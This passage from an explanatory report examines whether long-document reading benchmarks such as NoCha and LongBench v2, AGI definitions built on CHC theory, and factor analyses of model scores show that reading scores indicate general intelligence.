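When the benchmark launched, GPT-4o did best, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. Every open-weight model scored below 25%. Scores can fall that low because a model that can't tell two similar claims apart tends to give both the same answer, which makes the pair count as wrong. If each claim had been marked separately, GPT-4o would have scored 77%.

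The human figure of 97.4% is for single claims, of which the checkers got 148 out of 152. If their four disagreements fell in four different pairs out of 76, they would have got about 95% of the pairs right. The sample is small, and each checker covered only one book, but an error of a few points would not account for a gap of around 40 points.

### Finding a fact and putting a book together

Before NoCha, developers often tested long-text models with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides an unrelated sentence in a long text and asks for the information in it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a standard version with texts of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but 40.2% on NoCha. The hidden sentence stands out from the text around it, and a model can answer the question from that sentence alone.

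Karpinska and colleagues had readers mark how much of the book someone would need to judge each of 121 pairs. The table shows the average accuracy of the six commercial models with the whole book, and of GPT-4o with only excerpts. The researchers chose the excerpts with a standard search method that ranks pieces of text by the words they share with the claim. The 50 best matches made up about 17% of a book on average.

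| What a reader needs | Share of the 121 pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The last two columns show the same order, with claims about the whole book harder than claims that depend on a sentence or two. The columns are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o was the best of the six models. The first row also has only 15 pairs.

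A claim about the mystery novel *How to Solve Your Own Murder* illustrates the last row. In scenes set in 1966, a young woman named Emily is pregnant, and either of two men could be the father. Near the end, in the present day, one of the men, John, tells the heroine that he is her grandfather. The heroine's mother was Emily's baby, so John was the father. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim that John was the father on the ground that the book never explicitly names the father. It found the relevant facts about 1966 but did not reinterpret them in light of the ending.

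The excerpts also serve as a partial-input baseline. On the pairs that all the commercial models could attempt, GPT-4o scored 58.2% with the whole book and 51.0% with the 50 excerpts. The excerpts were chosen by matching words and made up about a sixth of the text, yet GPT-4o kept nearly four-fifths of its lead over guessing. It still had to understand the excerpts, but having the rest of the book added fairly little to its overall score.

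### LongBench v2 and its human baseline

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of documents. It has 503 four-option multiple-choice questions. The texts include legal documents, financial reports, computer code and long conversations, and half of them are longer than 54,000 words. Only 72 questions are about novels. Some ask who the killer is in a detective story, and others ask for the order of minor events.

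The questions went through several stages:

1. An educated reader uploaded a document that he or she had read or used, and wrote a question about it. The instructions ruled out questions that asked only for a stated fact.
2. Three fairly small language models tried to answer. If all three were right, the writer had to make the question harder.
3. A human expert then tried, with the document open and a search tool available. If the expert answered correctly within three minutes, the question went back to its writer.
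4. After 15 minutes, the expert could give up and answer "I don't know".

Bai and colleagues report that human experts scored 53.7% and OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 57.7%. The 4-point lead is uncertain because, with 503 questions, chance alone could move a score by about 4 points in either direction.

The human score also measures how well the experts could search and skim, which is different from comprehension. They had 15 minutes, and reading a text of 54,000 words at 250 words a minute would take about three and a half hours. Bai and colleagues sorted the questions partly by how the experts had done. People scored 100% on the 192 "easy" questions and 25.1% on the 311 "hard" ones, about the same as guessing, and the overall figure of 53.7% is the average across both groups. These scores therefore don't show that o1-preview understands long documents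 better than people who have read them.

The experts correctly answered 64% of the detective questions and 75% of those about the order of events, although nobody can read a novel in 15 minutes. Many of these questions must therefore be answerable from a small part of the book, such as the last chapter of a detective story.

Results for the longest documents support the same doubt. For 108 questions, the text is longer than 128,000 words. o1-preview can take in at most 128,000 tokens, roughly 100,000 words of English, so Bai and colleagues cut out the middle of each text to make it fit. The model still scored 58.1% on these questions, about the same as its score on the whole test.

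Bai and colleagues also tested models without the documents, a check that Kaushik and Lipton had asked for in 2018. GPT-4o scored 33.1% overall without any document and 50.1% with one. On questions about a single document, which include those about novels, having the text raised its score by less than 9 points, from 40.0% to 48.6%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the documents in training. The answer options may also have given clues, as they did in the experiments by Balepur and colleagues. On questions about tables and other structured data, GPT-4o scored only 18.2% without the document and 51.5% with it, so those questions are much better evidence that a model used what it was given.

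### Scores since the tests appeared

| Test | Guessing | Best score at launch | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCha | 25% | 55.8%, GPT-4o (June 2024) | 67.4%, o1-preview (February 2025) | 97.4% of single claims |
| LongBench v2 | 25% | 57.7%, o1-preview (December 2024) | 63.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro (July 2025) | 53.7% within 15 minutes |

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports the later NoCha score and names o1-preview as the leader at the time. The leaderboard on the *LongBench v2* website has entries up to July 2025. Three models there scored above 60%, and the best led the human baseline by nearly 10 points. Stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are a lower bound on what AI can do in late 2026.

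The highest-scoring models on both tests reason at length before they answer. On LongBench v2, o1-preview scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-4o, which answered directly. This suggests that some earlier failures happened because models answered too quickly, not because they couldn't use the text.

Pham and colleagues also measured how much practice helps. They had language models summarise 479 out-of-copyright books chapter by chapter and then write true and false claims from the summaries. After training on about 16,000 of these claims, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims of the same kind about books it had not trained on. On NoCha, a very similar test of whole books, it improved only from 16.5% to 32.2%, which is not far above chance. Pham and colleagues think this is because claims written by people, like those in NoCha, often depend on details that a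 summary leaves out.

### Why models fail

A wrong answer about a novel can have several causes, and they do not all count equally against a model's intelligence. The simplest is that the text exceeds the model's input limit. If the tester cuts out the middle to make it fit, the model may never see the evidence it needs, and a person missing half the pages would fail too.

Irrelevant text is another cause of errors. NoCha includes four collections of short stories, so Karpinska and colleagues could ask the same questions with either the whole collection or just the relevant story. Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' scores were fairly steady. Claude had the evidence in both conditions and evidently could use it, but the other stories lowered its accuracy.

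Fiction.liveBench, which the research organisation Epoch AI includes in its collection of benchmark results, makes this comparison more systematically. It has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for amateur writers. Each story comes in several lengths, from a nearly minimal version to the original, and every version keeps the details needed to answer the questions. If a model answers correctly with the short version but wrongly with the original, the added length caused the error. If it fails with both, the problem is more likely to be inference.

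Inference was part of the problem in 2024, because no model came close to a perfect score even when the text was a single short story. Marcus's test requires models to go beyond the literal text, and some errors were failures to do this. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, the ghost of the heroine's grandmother plays music to cheer her up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that called the ghost benevolent, because the book does not explicitly describe her that way.

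The six commercial models' accuracy also varied by genre, averaging 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. Length cannot explain the whole pattern, since the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models rely on prior knowledge of the real world, which helps less when the author has invented the world. If so, the models are weak in an ability that general intelligence requires, dealing with situations unlike those in the training data. The claims about fantasy novels may also have been harder.

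### What a high score would add

NoCha is better protected against shortcuts than most earlier tests. A model sees one claim at a time, so it can't compare the true and false claims in a pair and pick the more plausible. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the test private and have promised to add new books. The protection against contamination still weakens as the books age, because the training data for a 2026 model may include a novel from 2023, or at least its reviews. High scores would be most informative on books published after the model's training ended.

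A model can misread a novel and still answer correctly on NoCha. Three members of the team checked the models' explanations for seven books they had read. The explanation was wrong for 21.7% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. A written explanation does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the correct answers were not necessarily lucky. Still, these figures show that a tester who wants to know whether a model followed the plot should ask for more than "true" or "false".

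If a current model judged 95% of pairs correctly on novels it could not have seen, in all genres and with sound explanations, no shortcut described so far would account for the result. It would be strong evidence that the model can build and revise a coherent picture of people, places and motives over 100,000 words, which is close to what psychologists call a situation model. It would also be better evidence of general intelligence than a high score on SQuAD, because keeping track of a large, changing situation is useful in many tasks besides reading.

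LongBench v2 covers more kinds of document, and a passing score on it is one of the criteria in a 2025 definition of AGI. But passing would be weaker evidence that a model understands whole books, since people and models could answer many of the questions from part of the text or without it.

A claim also indicates what the model should look for. Someone who reads a contract or a patient's history often has to notice, without a prompt, that a detail on page 200 changes the meaning of something on page 3. Marcus and Brundage's judges could test for this with open questions, and Dunietz and colleagues suggested letting a suspicious examiner ask about the same fact in several ways. Neither method would test whether a model that understands a character's plan could make and carry out one of its own.

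## A definition of AGI that counts reading as one component

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, meant to cover the main things such an adult can do, and scores a system out of 10 points on each. Reading and writing together make up one of the ten, and reading comprehension accounts for 3 of the 100 points. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who proposed testing whether an AI can follow the plot of a novel, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the list.

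### Where the ten abilities come from

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is based on more than a century of mental test results. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability was partly responsible. Cattell and Horn later argued for several broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems and using acquired knowledge. In 1993 Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results.

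These psychologists used factor analysis, a method for identifying a few underlying dimensions that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. It starts from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 1 means that people's scores on two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together. The correlations below are invented.

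| | Reading | Vocabulary | Rotating shapes | Folding paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Folding paper | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

The correlations among the four tests are all positive, so a single dimension, which psychologists call the general factor, can account for part of the variation in all of them. But it cannot explain why reading scores correlate much more strongly with vocabulary scores than with scores on rotating shapes. An analyst would therefore add a verbal factor and a spatial factor.

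CHC theory has the same form on a larger scale, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Reading comprehension is a narrow ability within the broad ability of reading and writing. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the makers of almost all major individual intelligence tests had adopted the theory, openly or not, by the 2000s. Some psychologists, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, have challenged it because they think the general factor explains most of what the tests measure and the broad abilities add little.

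*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades several definitions of AGI, rates this one highly for breadth because its list of abilities comes from an existing psychological theory. Since the list was fixed beforehand, nobody can quietly drop an ability that a favoured system lacks. GLUE and SuperGLUE were not based on a comparable list.

However, the theory describes how abilities vary from person to person. It doesn't assign each broad ability a tenth of intelligence, or establish that a machine's abilities divide up along the same lines. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights themselves to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

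### Three points for reading

A system can earn one point for reading at each of three levels.

| Level | Example question | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | What was too large, if the trophy would not fit in the suitcase "because it was too large"? | Above 85% on WinoGrande |
| Paragraph | Why do people call Mars the Red Planet? | Above 85% on CoQA, 90% on ReCoRD and 80% on LAMBADA |
| Document | How long is the warranty on the battery in this product manual? | Above 55% on LongBench v2, with a hallucination rate below 1% |

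Siva Reddy, Danqi Chen and Christopher Manning built CoQA from conversations in which one online worker asked another questions about a passage. Many of the questions make sense only in light of earlier ones. In one conversation about a woman's eightieth birthday, the questioner asks whether she expected any visitors, then "How many?" and then "Who?". CoQA accepts free-form answers and scores them with F1, the word-overlap measure that SQuAD also uses. People score 88.8 on CoQA by this measure.

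In LAMBADA, a 2016 test by Denis Paperno and colleagues, the system must supply the last word of a passage from a novel. As a partial-input check, the team kept only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In one passage, a couple talk about nearly losing an unplanned baby, and the man asks whether she thinks he would want her to have a "miscarriage", which is the word to be supplied. None of the language models the team tried got 1% right. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 76% when given no examples.

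The hallucination rate comes from a test by the software company Vectara, in which models summarise documents and a program estimates how often the summaries contain claims the documents don't support. Hendrycks and colleagues include the rate because a good reader should also notice when a text doesn't answer a question.

These pass marks are modest. UNICORN passed the one for WinoGrande, but Kocijan and colleagues were not convinced that it had common sense. The mark for LongBench v2 is barely above the score of people given 15 minutes per question, and o1-preview beat it on the longest documents even with the middle of each text missing. A system could therefore pass that part of the document-level test without being able to understand a whole document. All the tests are in English, and current models can do much worse in other languages.

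Hendrycks and colleagues define tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. They usually treat a score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, although they call reliable success on Winograd schemas sufficient for the sentence-level point. They ask testers to reword questions, in case a developer has trained a model on the originals, and to use better tests as these appear. This approach makes the score harder to game but leaves more to the tester's judgement, so two testers may give the same model different scores.

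### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
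| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 got 2 of the 3 points for reading comprehension, and GPT-5 got all 3. GPT-4 evidently lost the point for documents, since Hendrycks and colleagues say it couldn't take in enough text at once. Only one of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from reading comprehension, while mathematics, reasoning and hearing together contributed 19.

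Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it starts each session without having learned from the last one. GPT-5 could discuss a friend's draft only while the text was in its context window, whereas a person who had read it could still discuss its ending the next day. Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom helped write the definition, expect ordinary engineering to fill most of the other gaps but think memory needs a breakthrough. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

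In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5, so its total of 57 is out of date as a measure of current AI. Even so, GPT-5 got full marks for reading while lacking nearly half of what the definition requires, so by this definition a perfect reading score is a poor proxy for general intelligence.

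The 3 points understate how much the rest of the test depends on reading. A system that could not read at all would lose far more than 3 points, because much of the test is given as text, and the system could not start on a written history question or logic puzzle. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the ten abilities depend on one another. Their scores fit the view that reading is close to necessary for general intelligence, at least in a system tested through text, but far from sufficient.

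### Disputes about the total

A total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory and be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the average itself. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

average = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*),

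where each *s* is a system's score for one ability and *n* is the number of abilities. With *p* at 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores count for more. At 0 the formula itself is undefined, and Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the *n*th root. The invented systems below have two abilities each.

| Scores | Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) |
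|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 30 | 18 |

Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7% and GPT-5 24%. On this measure, improving a strong skill adds little while another skill is near zero, but losing a skill altogether lowers the score a lot. It is therefore better than a fixed 3 points at capturing the idea that reading is necessary but not sufficient.

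The exact figures depend on an arbitrary choice about how to handle zeros. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise it to about 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, because the two percentages measure different things and could be close by chance.

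A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, objects to the rules about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat searching stored documents as a workaround for a model's poor memory, and they switch such tools off in the memory tests. Yet they let GPT-5 write out its reasoning, which the post describes as using a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. The post also asks why an AGI should have to be a single unit like a human mind, since several parts might be intelligent only in combination. The systems reply to Searle's room raised a version of the same question, about what belongs to the system.

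Hendrycks and colleagues defend their rule on practical grounds. They argue that keeping everything in context requires a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last weeks, and that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience. These are claims about how well the workarounds perform, and testers could check them by giving a system its tools and a task that lasts a month. If the system did as well as a person, a zero for memory would reflect its design more than its abilities.

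### Language and thought in the brain

The definition treats reading and reasoning as separate abilities, and brain research gives this some support. In 2024 the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* that language is mainly a tool for communication rather than thought. Piantadosi had earlier defended the idea that language models can learn meaning from text.

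Part of the evidence comes from brain scans. Researchers find a person's language areas by comparing how the brain responds to sentences and to strings of nonsense words, then give the same person other tasks. The language areas respond strongly to sentences, whether heard or read, but hardly at all to sums or logic problems, which engage other areas.

Strokes provide a stronger test than brain scans, which show only which areas are active, not which are needed. Some people with severe damage to the language areas could barely understand or produce a sentence, but several of them could still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what caused an event. Fedorenko and her co-authors also point to people with intellectual disabilities whose language is largely intact, so fluent language does not guarantee good reasoning even in humans.

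The stroke patients had used language for decades before their injury, so these cases do not show that anyone could learn as much without it. Fedorenko and her co-authors accept that language lets people pass on knowledge, but their evidence is about what an adult brain needs while thinking.

Separate brain systems are also compatible with the positive correlations behind CHC theory, because good health or schooling can improve a child's reading and reasoning together. In that case, a person's reading score is evidence about their reasoning because of how people develop. A machine develops differently, so the same score may be weaker evidence about its reasoning.

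Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues, including Fedorenko, applied this research to language models in 2024. They distinguished formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Choosing "are" rather than "is" in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" takes formal competence. Working out from that sentence whether someone can open the cabinet also takes knowledge and reasoning. They judged that the models of the time had largely mastered formal competence but were inconsistent in functional competence.

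Reading comprehension involves both language processing and reasoning. To build a situation model of a story, a reader has to parse its sentences, then reason about motives and causes. The brain evidence therefore counts most strongly against treating tests of grammar or simple paraphrase as tests of thought. It counts less against using questions about a whole novel for this purpose, because a reader can answer them only by thinking about what the sentences describe.

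### Reasoning recorded in text

A machine might also learn to reason in a way that people do not. Text records people's thinking, including proofs, arguments and explanations, and a system that predicted this text well enough might have to model the reasoning that produced it. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective novel that stops just as the detective is about to name the culprit, where a system has to work out who did it in order to predict the next word.

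An experiment with the board game Othello shows, on a small scale, that learning to predict moves can give a model a usable picture of the game. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to suit the new position.

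Othello has a few exact rules, and the researchers could generate millions of games. Ordinary text leaves out much of the reasoning behind it, and a system can often predict the next word in simpler ways. In Sutskever's example, it might name the culprit because it had seen a review of the novel or learned that the culprit is seldom the obvious suspect. The systems of 2019 had learned from a great deal of text but still gave the same answer to both halves of some Winograd pairs. Learning to predict text can lead a system to reason, but a good score on familiar kinds of text is not enough to show that this has happened.

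After training models such as o1 to predict text, developers trained them further by rewarding correct answers to problems. These models did better on several of the reading tests in this report. That fits the view of Mahowald and colleagues that formal and functional competence may need different training. It also shows how much reasoning developers could build on a system that began by predicting text.

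### Buying skill with training data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer and AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill at a task to almost any level by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so its score reflects what they supplied as well as what the system can do for itself. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking account of how much a system already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks were.

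Training on tens of thousands of questions raised RoBERTa's score on WinoGrande by about 20 points with no change in the model's design. If people can do the task after reading one page of instructions, the fairest comparison would also report how much practice the people and the model each had. Reading benchmarks almost never report this.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues only partly meets Chollet's objection. It gives 10 points for reasoning about new problems, including puzzles like Chollet's, and another 10 for storing what a system learns, but most of the points are for skills and knowledge that a system already has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related criticism that the definition requires competence in many areas but not the ability to carry that competence over to new conditions.

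According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, Yann LeCun and co-authors take the objection further by arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that people overlook this because they cannot see their own blind spots. They would judge AI by how quickly and reliably it learns new tasks, not by a checklist of human skills. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has responded to similar arguments by saying that brains are still extremely general, even though they cannot solve every possible problem. On either view, a high reading score would matter less than how little help the system needed to reach it.

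### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed his own tests, the ARC-AGI series, around tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. The first two versions use grid puzzles like those Mitchell's group gave to reasoning models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version. Every task in the second version was solvable by at least two members of the public without training. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps the scored tasks hidden to limit contamination.

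ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small interactive games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out a way to reach them. Almost none of this involves reading. At release, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that other tests measured knowledge more than reasoning, and that a rapid rise in scores on this one would be real progress toward AGI.

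The rise came within six months. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the Standard one lets the model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company let it retain its reasoning and compress old material. Part of the original gap therefore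 came from trouble remembering earlier events in a game rather than trouble working out the rules. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models on the standard harness, but it is not necessarily the better measure of what Astra can do.

The adapter results were strong by Chollet's standard of efficiency. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, on average. But counting actions measures only how efficiently a system learns during the game. It leaves out earlier training, when a developer could have improved the system's skill by training it on similar games. ARC Prize says that saturating the test would not prove AGI, because its closed and predictable games lack the complexity of the real world.

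Low scores on such tests can also be hard to interpret. Khoja and Hiscott describe an experiment in which enlarging ARC puzzles, without changing their logic, made models do much worse. The models may have had trouble seeing the grid rather than finding the rule.

Even with these doubts, the results count against using reading scores as a general measure of progress. GPT-5 had full marks for reading comprehension in 2025, yet the best models of March 2026 made almost no progress in games that people can learn by playing. Six months later, Astra solved most of what they had failed. A test on which models already had full marks could not have revealed the weakness or the later improvement.

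## Whether reading scores go with other abilities across models

People who do well on reading exams tend to do fairly well in other subjects. If the same is true of AI models, a reading score is evidence of general ability, even if the questions test only reading. This is the strongest statistical argument for treating reading scores as evidence of progress toward general intelligence. Researchers can check whether these abilities go together in models, because developers have run thousands of models on the same tests.

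So far, models with high reading scores tend to score high on tests of other abilities. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether newer models will follow the same pattern.

### Models as test takers

In people, scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a single general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives these figures as the standard for comparison. To look for a similar factor in AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

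The usual equation for one model is

*x* = *Lf* + *e*.

Here *x* is the list of the model's scores, and *f* is a shorter list of underlying abilities. *L* holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each ability. The last term, *e*, covers everything else, such as luck or the odd wording of one test. Researchers know only the scores, so they use a program to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. For example, if two tests had only one ability in common and their loadings on it were 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

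A general factor describes differences between test takers, not how good they are. A class of seven-year-olds or a set of poor language models can have one. It also cannot reveal an ability that every model lacks, because a test on which every model scores zero does not correlate with anything. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories.

### Reading, knowledge and arithmetic

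Ilić and Gignac took their data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In March 2024 it listed scores for 3,862 models, many of them near copies. Ilić and Gignac removed the near copies, partly by comparing the models' names, and kept 591 models for their main analysis. They then chose 12 tests and classed three of them as reading tests. Two of these use history questions with long passages, and the third is WinoGrande, the large set of Winograd-style sentences.

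The table shows how scores on the reading tests correlated with scores on some of the others.

| | European history passages | US history passages | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| US history passages | 0.97 | – | 0.89 |
| Law, ethics and philosophy | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous knowledge | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Algebra and statistics | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| School maths word problems | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
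| Elementary mathematics | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73 across the 12 tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, more than in people. Reading scores therefore helped predict other abilities, some much better than others. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two tests have in common, so the US history scores shared about 90% of their variation with law, ethics and philosophy, but only 25% with elementary mathematics.

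The very high correlations are also a problem for measuring reading. Bean and colleagues note that a valid test should correlate with tests of similar abilities and not with tests of different ones. These reading tests do not meet that standard, since WinoGrande correlated slightly more with miscellaneous knowledge than with the US history passages. A model could answer some of the history questions from what it learned in training, which would help explain the pattern.

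Ilić and Gignac found that the data fit a model with a general factor and a smaller factor for reading and knowledge combined. The model they had expected, with separate abilities for reading and writing, specialised knowledge, mathematics, and reasoning about new problems, did not fit. Reading and knowledge overlap similarly in people, with a correlation of 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren.

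The general factor may look stronger in models than in people partly because of the tests. The median test had 300 questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. All 12 tests also used text, and none measured spatial ability. But this does not seem to fully explain the difference, because even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

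Ilić and Gignac were unsure whether they had found general intelligence or general achievement, so they chose the more neutral name "artificial general ability". A model might do well on every test because it can work out answers to new problems, or because its training covered more of the material. Correlations alone cannot separate these explanations. François Chollet has raised a related objection, that developers can use more training data to raise a model's skill without making it more intelligent.

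### Comprehension and reasoning as separate abilities

In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of tests assembled by Percy Liang and others. The correlations between tasks were again mostly positive, averaging 0.56, but three factors described the scores better than one and together explained 82% of the variation.

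Burnell and colleagues interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (skill at predicting the next word). The table gives the loadings of some tasks on two of these factors.

| Task | Comprehension | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, questions about books and film scripts | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| bAbI, artificial stories about people and objects | 0.44 | 0.40 |
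| LSAT questions | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| School maths word problems | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, so they shared about a quarter of their variation. One of Cohere's Command models had the highest comprehension score, 1.40 on a scale where the average is zero, but scored only 0.50 for reasoning. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored lower for comprehension, at 1.21, but much higher for reasoning, at 3.58.

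Training could also improve some abilities and worsen others. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting the next word. Burnell and colleagues found no clear difference in comprehension.

These results are tentative. With only 29 models, the plausible range for the correlation of 0.51 runs from 0.19 to 0.73, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. A second statistical method gave similar factors, but it used the same models. Two OpenAI models scored above 3 for reasoning, while no other model scored much above 1, so the reasoning factor may depend heavily on whatever was unusual about those two.

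The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were positively correlated, so a general factor could account for part of what they share, as it does in the CHC theory of human abilities. In both studies, reading scores predicted some abilities much better than others, which is the important result for inferring general intelligence from reading scores.

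### Predicting performance on new tasks

A reading score would be more useful if it helped predict a model's performance on tasks it had not been tested on. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined whether a few standard benchmarks could do this. They collected 77 models' scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills, then applied principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that replaces many scores with a few weighted sums.

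The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues described the first as general ability because it was close to an average of all the test scores. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming.

To predict a new task, they used an equation of this form:

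predicted score = σ(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*).

Each *S* is a model's score on one component, and each *β* is that component's weight for the new task. The constant *α* adjusts for the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, so scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights from weaker models and used them to predict how stronger models would do.

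Ruan and colleagues' method accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which a model must carry out in several steps, using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is good evidence that ordinary benchmark scores can help predict performance on quite different tasks. But programming skill mattered most for the prediction, and the benchmarks closest to reading tests were WinoGrande and a multilingual version of the Winograd test. The result supports using a varied set of tests, but does not show that a reading score would have been enough.

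### The effect of model size

Models may do well on many tests simply because they are large. Similarly, among pupils aged 5 to 15, those who read better also tend to run faster, because older children are better at both. The link might disappear among pupils of the same age.

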